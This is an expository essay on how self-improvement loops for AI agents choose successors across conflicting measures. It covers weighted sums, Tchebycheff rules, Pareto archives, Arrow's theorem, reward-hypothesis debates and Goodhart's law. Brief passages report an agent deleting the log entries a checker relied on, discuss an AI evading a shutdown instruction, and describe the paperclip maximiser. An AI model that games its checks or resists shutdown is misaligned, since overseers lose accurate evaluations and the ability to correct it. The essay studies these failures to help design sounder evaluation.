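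Two theorems in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) give general results on which candidates a weighted sum can select. If all the weights are positive, the winner is always undominated. On a convex frontier, every undominated candidate comes first or ties for first under some set of weights, but a non-convex frontier may have whole stretches that no set of weights can select. *SURF* (2026) demonstrates this numerically on two smoothly curved non-convex frontiers. Weighted sums with evenly spaced weights found only the two endpoints of each, while the Tchebycheff rule found 16 distinct points.

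A weighted sum sometimes has no highest-scoring option. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, use the example of fencing off a rectangle with as much area and as little fence as possible. Every square is undominated, because no other rectangle encloses as much area with the same length of fence. With equal weights, a square of side t scores t²/2 − 2t. This score is lowest at t = 2 and then rises without limit, so for any square there is a larger one that scores higher.

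Weighted sums have other problems even when the frontier is convex. They let a high score on one measure make up for a very low score on another, which is how A can tie for first while failing 70% of its security tests. They also depend on units. In *ParetoSaddler*, Qian, Park and colleagues (2026) write the weighted sum of an agent's quality Q and its cost C as Q − λC. Reporting cost in cents instead of dollars without changing λ makes cost count a hundred times as much. Rescaling every measure to a common range avoids this, but someone still has to choose the range.

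Multiplying the scores penalises imbalance more than adding them does. The geometric mean of A's scores is √(90 × 30), or about 52, and C's is the same, so B wins with 55. Emmerich and Deutz describe an older industrial method that converts each measure to a desirability between 0 and 1 before multiplying, so a candidate with zero desirability on any measure scores zero overall. However, multiplying can select only those balanced candidates that sit in shallow dents in the trade-off curve. An agent at (50, 50) would lose to A or C under any weighted geometric mean.

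### The worst shortfall

The weighted Tchebycheff rule measures how far each candidate falls short of an ideal point z, which combines the best value on every measure. It then keeps only the largest weighted shortfall:

g(x) = max over j of λⱼ(zⱼ − fⱼ(x)),

where λⱼ is the weight on measure j. The lowest g wins. Take (90, 90) as the ideal point and give both measures a weight of ½. A falls short by 0 and 60, so its g is 30, and so is C's. B falls short by 35 on both measures, so its g is 17.5 and it wins. It would also win at any functionality weight between about 0.37 and 0.63.

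On the graph, the points with equal g form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can fit into a dent. Emmerich and Deutz state that, in general, for every point on the frontier, some choice of weights makes it a winner.

The rule scores each candidate only by its worst shortfall, so a candidate can tie with one that dominates it. An agent at (55, 70) has the same g as B, even though it is as functional as B and more secure. The usual fix is to add a very small multiple of the total shortfall to g, which breaks such ties in favour of the better agent.

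A subtler problem is that discovering a new agent can reverse the order of two older ones. Designers seldom know the best achievable value of each measure, so many systems set the ideal point at the best values found so far. Suppose agent D scores (75, 50). With the ideal point at (90, 90), D's worst shortfall is 40 and B's is 35, so B ranks higher. If the loop then finds an agent that scores 100 on functionality and 5 on security, the ideal point moves to (100, 90), even though hardly anyone would deploy that agent. B's worst shortfall becomes 45 while D's stays at 40, so D now ranks higher.

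A single Tchebycheff score still commits the loop to one set of weights. MOEA/D, an algorithm that Zhang and Li (2007) introduced, uses many sets at once. Each set of weights defines a subproblem with its own incumbent, and neighbouring subproblems share what they find. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, adapt it to evolve agent harnesses for functionality and security:

1. They spread the weights evenly between the two objectives and give every subproblem a starting harness.
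2. For each subproblem, a language model studies the incumbent's failures and writes a child harness.
3. The system measures the child on both objectives and updates the ideal point if the child has set a new best value.
4. The child replaces the incumbent of its own subproblem or a neighbouring one wherever it has a lower g under that subproblem's weights. It can replace at most two.

In the original algorithm, a child usually combines two parents from neighbouring subproblems, whereas Yu and colleagues use one parent. If five subproblems weighted functionality at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, our agents would fill them in the order C, C, B, A, A. B would keep the middle subproblem until another agent beat it at equal weights.

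Only experiments can show how often real agents form dented frontiers. On Yu and colleagues' secure-coding tasks, better harnesses often improved functionality and security together. In one run, the frontier shrank from two harnesses in the early generations to one at the end. Under those conditions the frontier has no dent for the rule to reach into, and they think the rule helped mainly by maintaining pressure on whichever objective was lagging.

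### Minimum standards and priorities

A hard threshold turns all but one of the measures into requirements:

maximise f₁(x), subject to fⱼ(x) ≥ εⱼ for every other measure j,

where εⱼ is the minimum for measure j. With a security minimum of 50, A drops out and B beats C on functionality. Thresholds can therefore select agents in a dent, and people find them easy to state and check. They suit cases where falling below some level really is unacceptable.

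A small change in the minimum can lead the rule to select a very different agent. If the security minimum rises from 55 to 56, the winner changes from B to C, and functionality falls from 55 to 30. If the minimum is above 90, no agent qualifies. The rule also stops rewarding security once an agent reaches the minimum, so, as Yu and colleagues point out, there is no selection pressure to improve it further.

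Gates in self-improvement loops often combine several thresholds. *RSI-PDEbench* (2026) tests agents that improve programs for solving partial differential equations. Its standard gate accepts an update only if all of the following hold:

- The overall error falls by more than 0.5%.
- No class of problems has an average error more than 5% higher, and no class loses a pass.
- No individual case has an error more than 25% higher.
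- The program runs validly and respects the starting and boundary conditions.

A gate this strict can block useful repairs, so a second rule can accept a rejected update if it makes at least one more case pass, keeps every existing pass, and meets similar limits on errors and failures.

*MetaShare* (2026) describes a simpler gate that multiplies the results of four yes-or-no checks: whether a patch applies, stays within the permitted files, compiles and has a reasonable size. A patch that fails any check scores 0 and all others score 1, so the gate can exclude patches but cannot rank the ones that pass.

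Allowances for small losses can add up. If a gate lets each new version have an error rate 5% higher than that of the version it replaces, ten such increases in a row make the error rate 63% higher. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing candidates with the first attempt. Its method searches for a better way to carry out a single request and measures task performance, the quality of the agent's steps, and safety. At the end, it discards any candidate that has lower task performance or safety than the first attempt.

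It then chooses among the remaining candidates lexicographically, comparing them on step quality first, on safety only if they tie, and on task performance only if they are still tied. On our three agents, a purely lexicographic rule picks A if functionality has priority and C if security does. If the starting version had scored 50 on both measures and neither score was allowed to fall, only B would qualify.

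Lexicographic order needs no weights, but it gives the second measure almost no influence, because two measured averages are seldom exactly equal. If functionality is compared first and security second, an agent at (90.1, 0) beats one at (90, 90). Treating small differences as ties gives security more influence, but it can make the rule circular. For example, if functionality scores within two points count as tied, then among agents at (50, 30), (51.5, 20) and (53, 10), the first beats the second and the second beats the third on security, but the third beats the first on functionality.

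### The price of refusing to combine

A Pareto archive avoids choosing weights, minimums or priorities. After each round it adds the new candidates and removes everything that another member dominates:

new archive = undominated members of (old archive ∪ new candidates).

With no size limit, this keeps A, B and C. An archive with limited space needs a further rule. NSGA-II, one of the most widely used evolutionary algorithms, handles this in a way that Emmerich and Deutz set out step by step:

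1. It creates as many children as there are parents and pools the two groups.
2. It puts all the undominated candidates in a first layer, removes them, puts the undominated ones among the rest in a second layer, and so on.
3. It fills the next generation one layer at a time.
4. If a layer doesn't fit, it keeps the candidates with the largest crowding distance, which is the gap between a candidate's nearest neighbours on either side, averaged over the measures.

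The fourth step keeps the population varied. Candidates at the ends of the frontier have an infinite crowding distance because they have a neighbour on only one side. If NSGA-II had room for only two of our agents, it would keep A and C and drop B.

Another family of algorithms judges a whole set by its hypervolume, the size of the region, measured from a reference point, that at least one member matches or beats. With (0, 0) as the reference point, our three agents cover an area of 5,125. Removing B would shrink that area by 625, and removing either A or C would shrink it by 1,050, so B would again be removed first. In both cases the choice comes from a preference for coverage that the designers built in, whether or not they thought of it as one.

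The bigger problem is that a gate that accepts only changes that dominate the incumbent can reject nearly everything when there are many measures. Suppose a change is equally likely to help or hurt each of m measures, independently of the others. The chance that it hurts none of them is 1/2ᵐ, which is one in 8 for three measures and one in 1,024 for ten.

An archive accepts too much for the same reason. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) calculate in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* that, under the same assumptions, one of two arbitrary candidates dominates the other with probability 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ for m objectives. On artificial test problems, they found that fewer than 5% of all possible solutions were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. In random groups of ten solutions, more than 70% were undominated with four objectives.

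Corne and Knowles (2007), in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, explain that when nearly every candidate is undominated, choosing parents by dominance comes close to choosing them at random. The loop then keeps a growing collection of agents but has little basis for choosing which ones to build on.

The independence assumption is rough. A better file-editing tool, for example, might improve functionality and security while also cutting costs. Such positive correlations make dominance more common, while conflicts between objectives make it rarer. Designers can therefore use more measures if the measures are positively correlated, though such measures also add less information.

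### Counting improvements

Since strict dominance rejects so much, it is tempting to accept any change that improves most of the measures. This needs no weights and sounds like common sense, but it can take a loop backwards. Suppose an agent has three scores and goes through three updates:

| Version | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| After update 1 | 19 | 29 | 9 |
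| After update 2 | 28 | 8 | 18 |
| After update 3 | 7 | 17 | 27 |

A rule that accepts any update improving two of three scores can leave a system worse on all three. In a sequence of three updates, each gains 9 points on two measures and loses 21 on the third, with a different measure falling each time. The rule accepts all three updates because it ignores the size of gains and losses, yet the final version scores 3 points below the original on every measure. A Pareto archive would have kept the first three versions and rejected the fourth. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with the incumbent would also have caught the decline.

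Corne and Knowles give a similar circular example for an existing method of ranking candidates by which is better on more objectives. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such cycles among real language models. They used data from HELM, an evaluation suite that records several measures for each model, on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. These are the results for formal logic, where shorter times and shorter outputs count as better:

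| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

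Averaging each model's ranks across the measures removes the cycles but makes the ranking depend on which other models are included. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5, but adding Llama 2 reversed their order. Llama 2 was the least accurate model in the comparison, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank by one place. Similar reversals appeared in 44 subjects.

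Majority comparisons are safe if, for example, the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that on each measure models rank highest at one position and lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them. A designer could check for it before relying on majority comparisons, but new candidates might violate it.

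Counting works much better when each measure is one task that an agent either passes or fails. All gains and losses then have the same size, so the number of wins minus the number of losses equals the change in total passes, and a total can't go round in circles. *GRASP* (2026) uses such a count to accept changes to an agent's library of skills. On a fixed sample of tasks, a new library must satisfy

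(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0,

where F is the number of previously failed tasks that now pass, R is the number of previously passed tasks that now fail, and F₀ and R₀ are the same counts when the current library runs again. Subtracting F₀ and R₀ allows for the fact that an agent's results vary between runs. A separate limit on regressions stops a library from gaining many new passes at the expense of many old ones.

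### Success on the same task

A pass rate for each measure does not show whether the passes fall on the same tasks. Suppose an agent writes working code on 70% of tasks and secure code on 70%. If these are the same tasks, 70% of its code is both working and secure. If they overlap as little as possible, the figure is only 40%, because the 30% that fail one test and the 30% that fail the other are then different tasks. In general, for pass rates p and q,

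max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ joint success ≤ min(p, q).

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. If the two kinds of success were independent, the joint rate would be 49%.

Joint success must lie between 20% and 30% for A and C, but it can be anywhere from 10% to 55% for B. For someone who needs code that is both working and secure, B could therefore be by far the best or by far the worst of the three, and no formula that uses only the two pass rates can show which.

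Joint success is often the most meaningful single number, because a secure program that doesn't work is no use to the person who asked for it. But it has drawbacks as a guide for search. If an agent learns to write secure code on tasks where its code doesn't yet work, its joint success rate doesn't rise, even if a later change would make that code work. The rate also falls quickly as requirements are added. An agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time meets all ten only 35% of the time. Yu and colleagues therefore guide their search with the two separate rates, which let the proposer see what went wrong on each task, and report joint success as their main result.

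### Searching with one rule and deploying with another

A loop can use one rule to decide which agents to build on and another to decide which one to release, and Qian and colleagues argue that it often should. An agent may look cheap only because some of its runs stop early. A patch that lets those runs finish raises both quality and cost. If the loop already applies the release rule's preference for cheap agents when choosing which agents to build on, it rejects the patch, and later rounds can't make the complete runs cheaper.

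A gate based on the equal-weight sum would reject B in favour of A or C. If one further change would have turned B into D, the agent at (75, 50), the loop would have missed D by applying its objective too early, even though D scores 62.5 on that same sum, higher than either A or C. Whether keeping agents like B is worth the extra evaluations depends on how often they lead to better ones.

In ParetoSaddler, the system that Qian and colleagues built, a candidate goes forward if it makes progress on either quality or cost without losing too much on the other:

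(ΔQ > 0 and ΔC ≤ ε_C) or (ΔC < 0 and ΔQ ≥ −ε_Q),

where ΔQ is the change in quality, ΔC is the percentage change in cost, and the two ε values are the permitted losses. The system runs each agent several times and requires the condition to hold in a large enough share of resampled results. On its own, a rule this loose could lead a chain of incumbents backwards, much like majority counting. ParetoSaddler guards against that by keeping every candidate that goes forward as a possible parent, including those that others dominate. It applies the final preference once the search budget has run out, and that preference can be a weighted sum, a minimum quality or a request for the whole frontier.

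Jiang and colleagues also keep a Pareto archive while searching. For each objective, they take the archive member that scores best on it as a parent and ask a language model to improve it further on that objective. They apply their minimums and priorities only when they choose the final candidate. Yu and colleagues release the most balanced harness, meaning the one with the highest value for the lower of its two scores. They choose from every child produced in the run, including those dropped during the search. This is the equal-weight Tchebycheff rule with an ideal point of (100, 100), and it would pick B. A team building a prototype that never touches the internet might prefer A, and one building a login system might prefer C. If the loop has kept all three, each team can choose without running the search again.

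## Whether one number can represent improvement in principle

A loop that keeps every undominated agent still has to release one of them, and whoever picks it is treating it as better than the rest. Researchers disagree about whether such choices always amount to maximising a single quantity. If they do, the right formula could replace separate scores for security and cost; otherwise, some reasonable ways of choosing a successor can't be expressed as such a formula.

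### The reward hypothesis and its critics

Much of the dispute comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of these rewards. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a separate claim about abilities. It argues that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence. For instance, a squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals.

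Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to lead to similar abilities. If that holds in a self-improvement loop, almost any demanding score might drive progress, even a crude one. An agent's growing abilities would then be no evidence that the score captures what the designers want. Silver and colleagues also note that one reward can represent a weighted combination of conflicting objectives, and that a person can supply the reward when nobody can define the goal in advance.

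In their reply, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and several collaborators object that sometimes no set of weights selects the best compromise, as with agent B in the previous section. A non-linear formula can select it, but may make learning harder. For example, if the goal is to do well on one measure while reaching a minimum on another, the agent gets no reward until the end of a task, because only then is it clear whether it has met the minimum.

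They also argue that people's preferences change. An agent that trains on a combined reward learns only about that combination, so if its users start to care more about safety, it has to learn a new policy (a rule for choosing actions). An agent that receives the reward's components separately can learn several policies in advance and switch between them.

Vamplew and colleagues' third argument concerns safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for each round pebble it collects and so learns to use tools, persuade people and even build a company. Vamplew and colleagues think this agent resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal at everyone's expense. They would add objectives for safety, law and social norms. This is a good argument against a narrow objective, but a single number can also include penalties for harm.

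The multi-objective method also turns the components into one number, but it does so inside the agent, with a formula that people can change. The usual method combines them before they reach the agent. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about when to discard the components. Keeping them takes more computation, and the amount grows with the number of objectives.

### What a consistent ranking requires

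John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when a single number can represent someone's preferences. Their theorem is about gambles, so it suits the choice of a successor, whose behavior in use is still uncertain after testing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adds a fifth axiom to the theorem's four.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it means for choosing successors |
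|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other | The designers can rank any two candidates or call them equally good |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | A series of real improvements can't lead back to the start |
| Independence | Mixing X and Y with the same third gamble, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | If some jobs will go to another agent anyway, that doesn't affect which candidate should do the rest |
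| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | A small gain justifies a small enough risk of a terrible outcome |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before X and Y multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that experience | An earlier update can't reverse which of two later updates is better |

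Preferences satisfy the first four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that X is at least as good as Y whenever its expected u is at least as high. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The fifth axiom allows a sum of rewards to produce this number:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is the first step, h is everything that follows, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is how much the rest counts. Without the fifth axiom, a reward can still equal the change in utility that each step brings, but calculating it may require a memory of everything that has happened.

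The fifth axiom matters if a loop gives each update a fixed number of points and adds them up, but a gate that compares whole agents doesn't need it. A tool for running tests might be the best possible update to a bare agent and nearly worthless to one that already has such a tool, so no fixed number of points is right for both agents.

A minimum standard for an average can violate independence. Take the three agents from the previous section, with functionality and security scores of A (90, 30), B (55, 55) and C (30, 90). If the rule is to maximise functionality with an average security score of at least 50, B beats A because A fails the minimum. Now suppose a coin flip sends half of all jobs to C, whichever agent handles the rest. Combining C with A gives averages of (60, 60), and combining it with B gives (42.5, 72.5). Both combinations meet the minimum, so A now beats B on functionality.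 Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a minimum violates continuity.

A theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955 has a stricter consequence. If the designers satisfy the first four axioms and are indifferent between any two gambles with the same average on every measure, their utility must be a weighted sum of the measures. Therefore, designers who want both scores to be high and care only about the two averages can't prefer B to both A and C without breaking an axiom. They can prefer B this way if they care about something the averages omit, such as how many programs are both working and secure. A utility that counts 1 for each such program and 0 for any other satisfies all four axioms.

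Continuity is controversial because some people want safety to have absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what James Griffin called "trumping", where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes this kind of priority for an instruction to shut down, so that no gain on a task could justify evading it.

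Without continuity, an ordered list of utilities can replace the single number, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for agents with such lists. But most people accept a tiny risk of death for a small gain, for example by driving to a shop. A team that says security always comes first may likewise make decisions that satisfy continuity.

### Limits on step-by-step rewards

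Several results that seem to rule out a single number apply only to Markov rewards, which depend on the agent's latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward captures the task. It also gives efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

An invented example shows how rewards can fail to express a task. An agent must write dates in two files using the same format, either 1 or 2. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for using each format in the first file, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards in the second. Using format 1 in both files must score higher than using format 1 and then format 2, so a₁ + b₁ > a₁ + b₂, which means b₁ > b₂. Using format 2 in both files must score higher than using format 2 and then format 1, so a₂ + b₂ > a₂ + b₁, which means b₂ > b₁. No rewards satisfy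 both conditions. Letting the reward for the second file depend on the format of the first solves the problem, so the reward needs memory rather than a second number.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study tasks where a rule ranks policies by several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes rules that put the rewards in strict priority order, rank policies by their lowest score, count the thresholds reached, or require a minimum on one reward. Under the lowest-score rule, for example, an agent that can earn either of two rewards at each step should choose the one it has earned less of so far, but it can't tell which one that is from the latest step alone.

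The theorem requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. A weaker test would only require the reward to make one chosen policy the best, and some reward can do that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. Skalse and Abate choose the stricter test because a search in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. That reasoning fits self-improvement loops, which compare only imperfect agents.

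Even so, neither result rules out a gate that uses one number. After testing, the gate can rank each candidate by the lower of its two pass rates. The limits matter more when a loop trains an agent with step-by-step rewards.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the hardest of the five axioms to take for granted. The game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, as quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026).

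In the opening example, Candidate B solved more tasks than Candidate A but left more security holes. Suppose the designers prefer neither. If they consider the two exactly equal, making A one cent cheaper per task should lead them to prefer A. If they still have no preference, philosophers often conclude that the two are incomparable.

Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, replies that this conclusion assumes transitivity. Someone who insists on completeness could give up transitivity instead and say that B is equal to both versions of A, even though the cheaper A is better than the original. A single number can't represent either position, because two unequal numbers can't both equal a third. The designers may also have a preference that they haven't worked out.

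A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences if one candidate counts as better than another only when all the functions agree. Suppose the designers accept both formulas from the opening example. One gives solved tasks and secure patches equal weight, and the other counts solved tasks double. Both formulas rank all three candidates above the incumbent, and both rank A and B above C. They disagree only about whether A or B is better. Pareto dominance settles two of the six comparisons between these versions, while the two formulas together settle five. A gate that requires the formulas to agree can make most decisions automatically and refer the rest to a person.

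Companies often train language models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Annotators may have to choose even when they can't compare the two, which hides the gaps in their preferences. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone in this position may choose at random and later reverse the choice. An AI system that learns from these choices will then treat the person as irrational, even though the reversal happened because the question forced a choice.

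### Benchmarks as voters

Designers who don't want to set weights could let each benchmark rank the candidates and treat the rankings as votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that voting has its own limits. With at least three candidates and two voters, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into one complete and transitive ranking while also meeting these conditions:

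- If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks that combine ranks, treating tasks as voters. Averaging ranks violates the second condition, which is why adding Llama 2 could reverse the order of two other models in the earlier example.

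Arrow's theorem doesn't cover benchmarks that average scores, because scores show how far apart two models are as well as which is ahead. But averaging treats a point on one task as worth the same as a point on another. Adding random labels to a task shrinks the differences between models on it, so the task counts for less in the average even if the models stay in the same order. Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. They found that the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could shift after irrelevant changes, although such differences are the main reason to include several tasks.

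Arrow's theorem is less restrictive in practice than in theory because real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of the cases they tested, compared with 67% for random rankings. Three accuracy measures always gave a consistent ranking, but one accuracy measure with two efficiency measures did so only 81% of the time. The cycles described earlier came from a search for combinations that fail, so they aren't typical.

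When voting gives no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 had one model that beat all the others. In 18 of the remaining 19, the group was smaller than the full set of models.

Arrow's theorem therefore shows that ranks alone contain too little information to rank candidates reliably when measures conflict, not that ranking them is impossible. The weights in a weighted score supply the missing information. A plain average has weights too. As *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) points out, it treats every test item as equally valuable. In the paper's model, the harm from equal weighting depends on how well each item matches people's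 priorities, how easily developers can improve on it and how much its results vary.

Sometimes users disagree with each other, and a single leaderboard can then fill its top positions with models that the same users support, leaving other users with nothing they like. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) uses social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to look for a set of top-ranked models that represents each large group fairly. *Metritocracy* (2025) takes a similar approach to choosing a small set of metrics that represents a larger one. This is a reason for a self-improvement loop to keep a few different successors when users really do want different things.

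### Choosing as if by a number

Defenders of a single number can reply that if a person or gate can always choose between candidates, and the choices never go in circles, those choices already rank the candidates as if by a score, even if no one wrote it down. For a finite list, each candidate's score can be the number of candidates it is at least as good as. A single score can also express strict priorities. If a loop runs 500 security tests and 500 functional tests, the formula 501 × security passes + functional passes always puts security first.

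This reply is correct, but such a number represents only a ranking. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as 1, 2 and 100, so they can't show whether improvement is speeding up. The formula with 501 also fails when outcomes are uncertain. Under it, a 1% chance of losing one security pass is acceptable in return for six more functional passes, because the expected loss of 5.01 is less than the gain of 6, but strict priority for security rules out this trade.

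Comparing the sizes of improvements requires the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues explain that, under these axioms, X is better than Y by as much as Z is better than W if an even chance of X or W is exactly as good as an even chance of Y or Z. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that reward numbers have meaning only through the preferences they represent. We can't use a score of 140 to explain why an agent is better unless someone has already judged what the points are worth.

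The reply also assumes completeness, and a well-known argument holds that designers can't safely do without it. Suppose a gate accepts any candidate that isn't clearly worse than the incumbent. It could replace the incumbent with an agent it can't rank against the incumbent, then replace that agent with a slightly worse version of the original. A gate that accepts only clear improvements avoids this, but it may reject an incomparable agent whose next update would have beaten the original.

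People often conclude that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility risks ending up with a result worse than one they could have had. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems cited for this claim establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, assumes that preferences are complete. *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes the original claim precise and proves that it is false in general. *Why not subagents* includes a defence of the claim and the objection that this defence considers only one short-sighted way of choosing with incomplete preferences.

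The safeguards described earlier, comparing each candidate with past versions and keeping an archive, also work when some agents can't be ranked against each other. Designers with incomplete preferences can therefore avoid ending up with an agent worse than an earlier version, without having to rank every pair of candidates.

Even if the designers' preferences are complete, the designers may be unable to specify the score in advance. Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward from preferences that satisfy the axioms, but it needs those preferences as input. In a self-improvement loop, the preferences would have to cover agents that nobody has seen yet. Before an agent deleted the log entries that a checker relied on, its designers had little reason to decide how many points to deduct for doing so. A person can judge such an agent once it exists, which helps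 the gate, but the proposer needs some indication of what counts as better before the agent exists.

The theorems apply to one fixed set of preferences, but a loop may run for months, and a team's preferences may change in that time. A team that counts solved tasks double would adopt Candidate B, and after a security breach it might weight the two measures equally and go back to A. No single score explains both decisions, although each maximises the score in use at the time. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the five-axiom theorem but treats open-ended evolution as a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from pursuing a set objective.

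If a team keeps only the total scores, it has to test every agent again when its priorities change. If it also keeps the separate results, it can apply the new weights in seconds. No one can tell from the totals alone, 140 for A and 136 for B, that B produces two and a half times as many insecure patches. None of the theorems requires discarding the separate results, so a loop can use one number for each decision and still store the measurements behind it.

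## What goes wrong when an imperfect measure is optimised

Storing every measurement lets a team change its weights later, but doesn't make the measurements accurate. All the scores in a self-improvement loop are proxies, and the loop optimises them unusually hard because each round starts from whatever scored well in the last. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. This can happen for several reasons, some of which only make a score too optimistic, while others make the highest-scoring candidate a bad choice.

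### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law, which often occur together. A loop that improves a coding agent could run into all four.

The regressional form comes from noise. A score depends on both quality and luck, so a gate that picks the highest score also selects for luck. If twenty equally good candidates each attempt 60 tasks, one will probably score higher than the others by chance, and the gate may adopt it even though it is no better.

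In the extremal form, selection pushes candidates into a range where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, shorter patches may have fewer bugs in the early rounds, so the designers reward short patches. Fifty rounds later, the agent writes patches so short that they leave out error handling. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The designers may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of data, or the relationship itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds beyond its design limit.

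The causal form requires an intervention. Suppose careful agents tend to write both many tests and good code, so the number of tests predicts the quality of the code. If the proposer adds an instruction to write twenty tests per patch, the number of tests goes up, but the agent is no more careful. A proposer that reads the scores and edits agents to raise them can cause this failure, but a gate that only chooses among finished agents does not.

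In the adversarial form, another actor with different goals responds to the measure. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In a self-improvement loop, the other actor can be the agent under test. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted log entries might be an example, but it is hard to know whether the agent was pursuing a goal or the search kept an edit that scored well. If the search kept the edit for its score, the failure would be causal, because the causal form includes any change that sets the measure directly.

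*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional form is just the unavoidable error of using an imperfect measure, whereas Goodhart's law suggests something going wrong unexpectedly. The dispute is partly about words, but the regressional form does differ from the others in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can correct for the noise. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the observed range.

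### How much of a lead is luck

The correction for noise is simple if quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution. As before, write a candidate's score as r = u + e, where u is its true quality and e is noise that averages zero. Then

expected u = μ + (r − μ) · V(u) / (V(u) + V(e)),

where μ is the average quality of all candidates and V is the variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a proof. If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so on average half of a selected candidate's lead will vanish.

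Suppose the true solve rates of an agent's possible successors average 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the noise in their test scores also has a standard deviation of 3 points. A candidate that scores 66% will then have a true solve rate of about 63% on average. A test of roughly 270 randomly chosen tasks produces this much noise. With only 60 tasks, the noise rises to about 6.3 points, and a candidate with the same score will have a true solve rate of about 61% on average.

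The formula uses a candidate's lead over the average candidate, which may be worse than the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent truly solves 60% of tasks and the average candidate solves 57%. A candidate that scores 62% then has an expected true rate of 59.5%, so a gate that adopts it for scoring above 60% will, on average, make the agent slightly worse. This could easily happen, since most proposed changes don't help, as the autoresearch runs showed.

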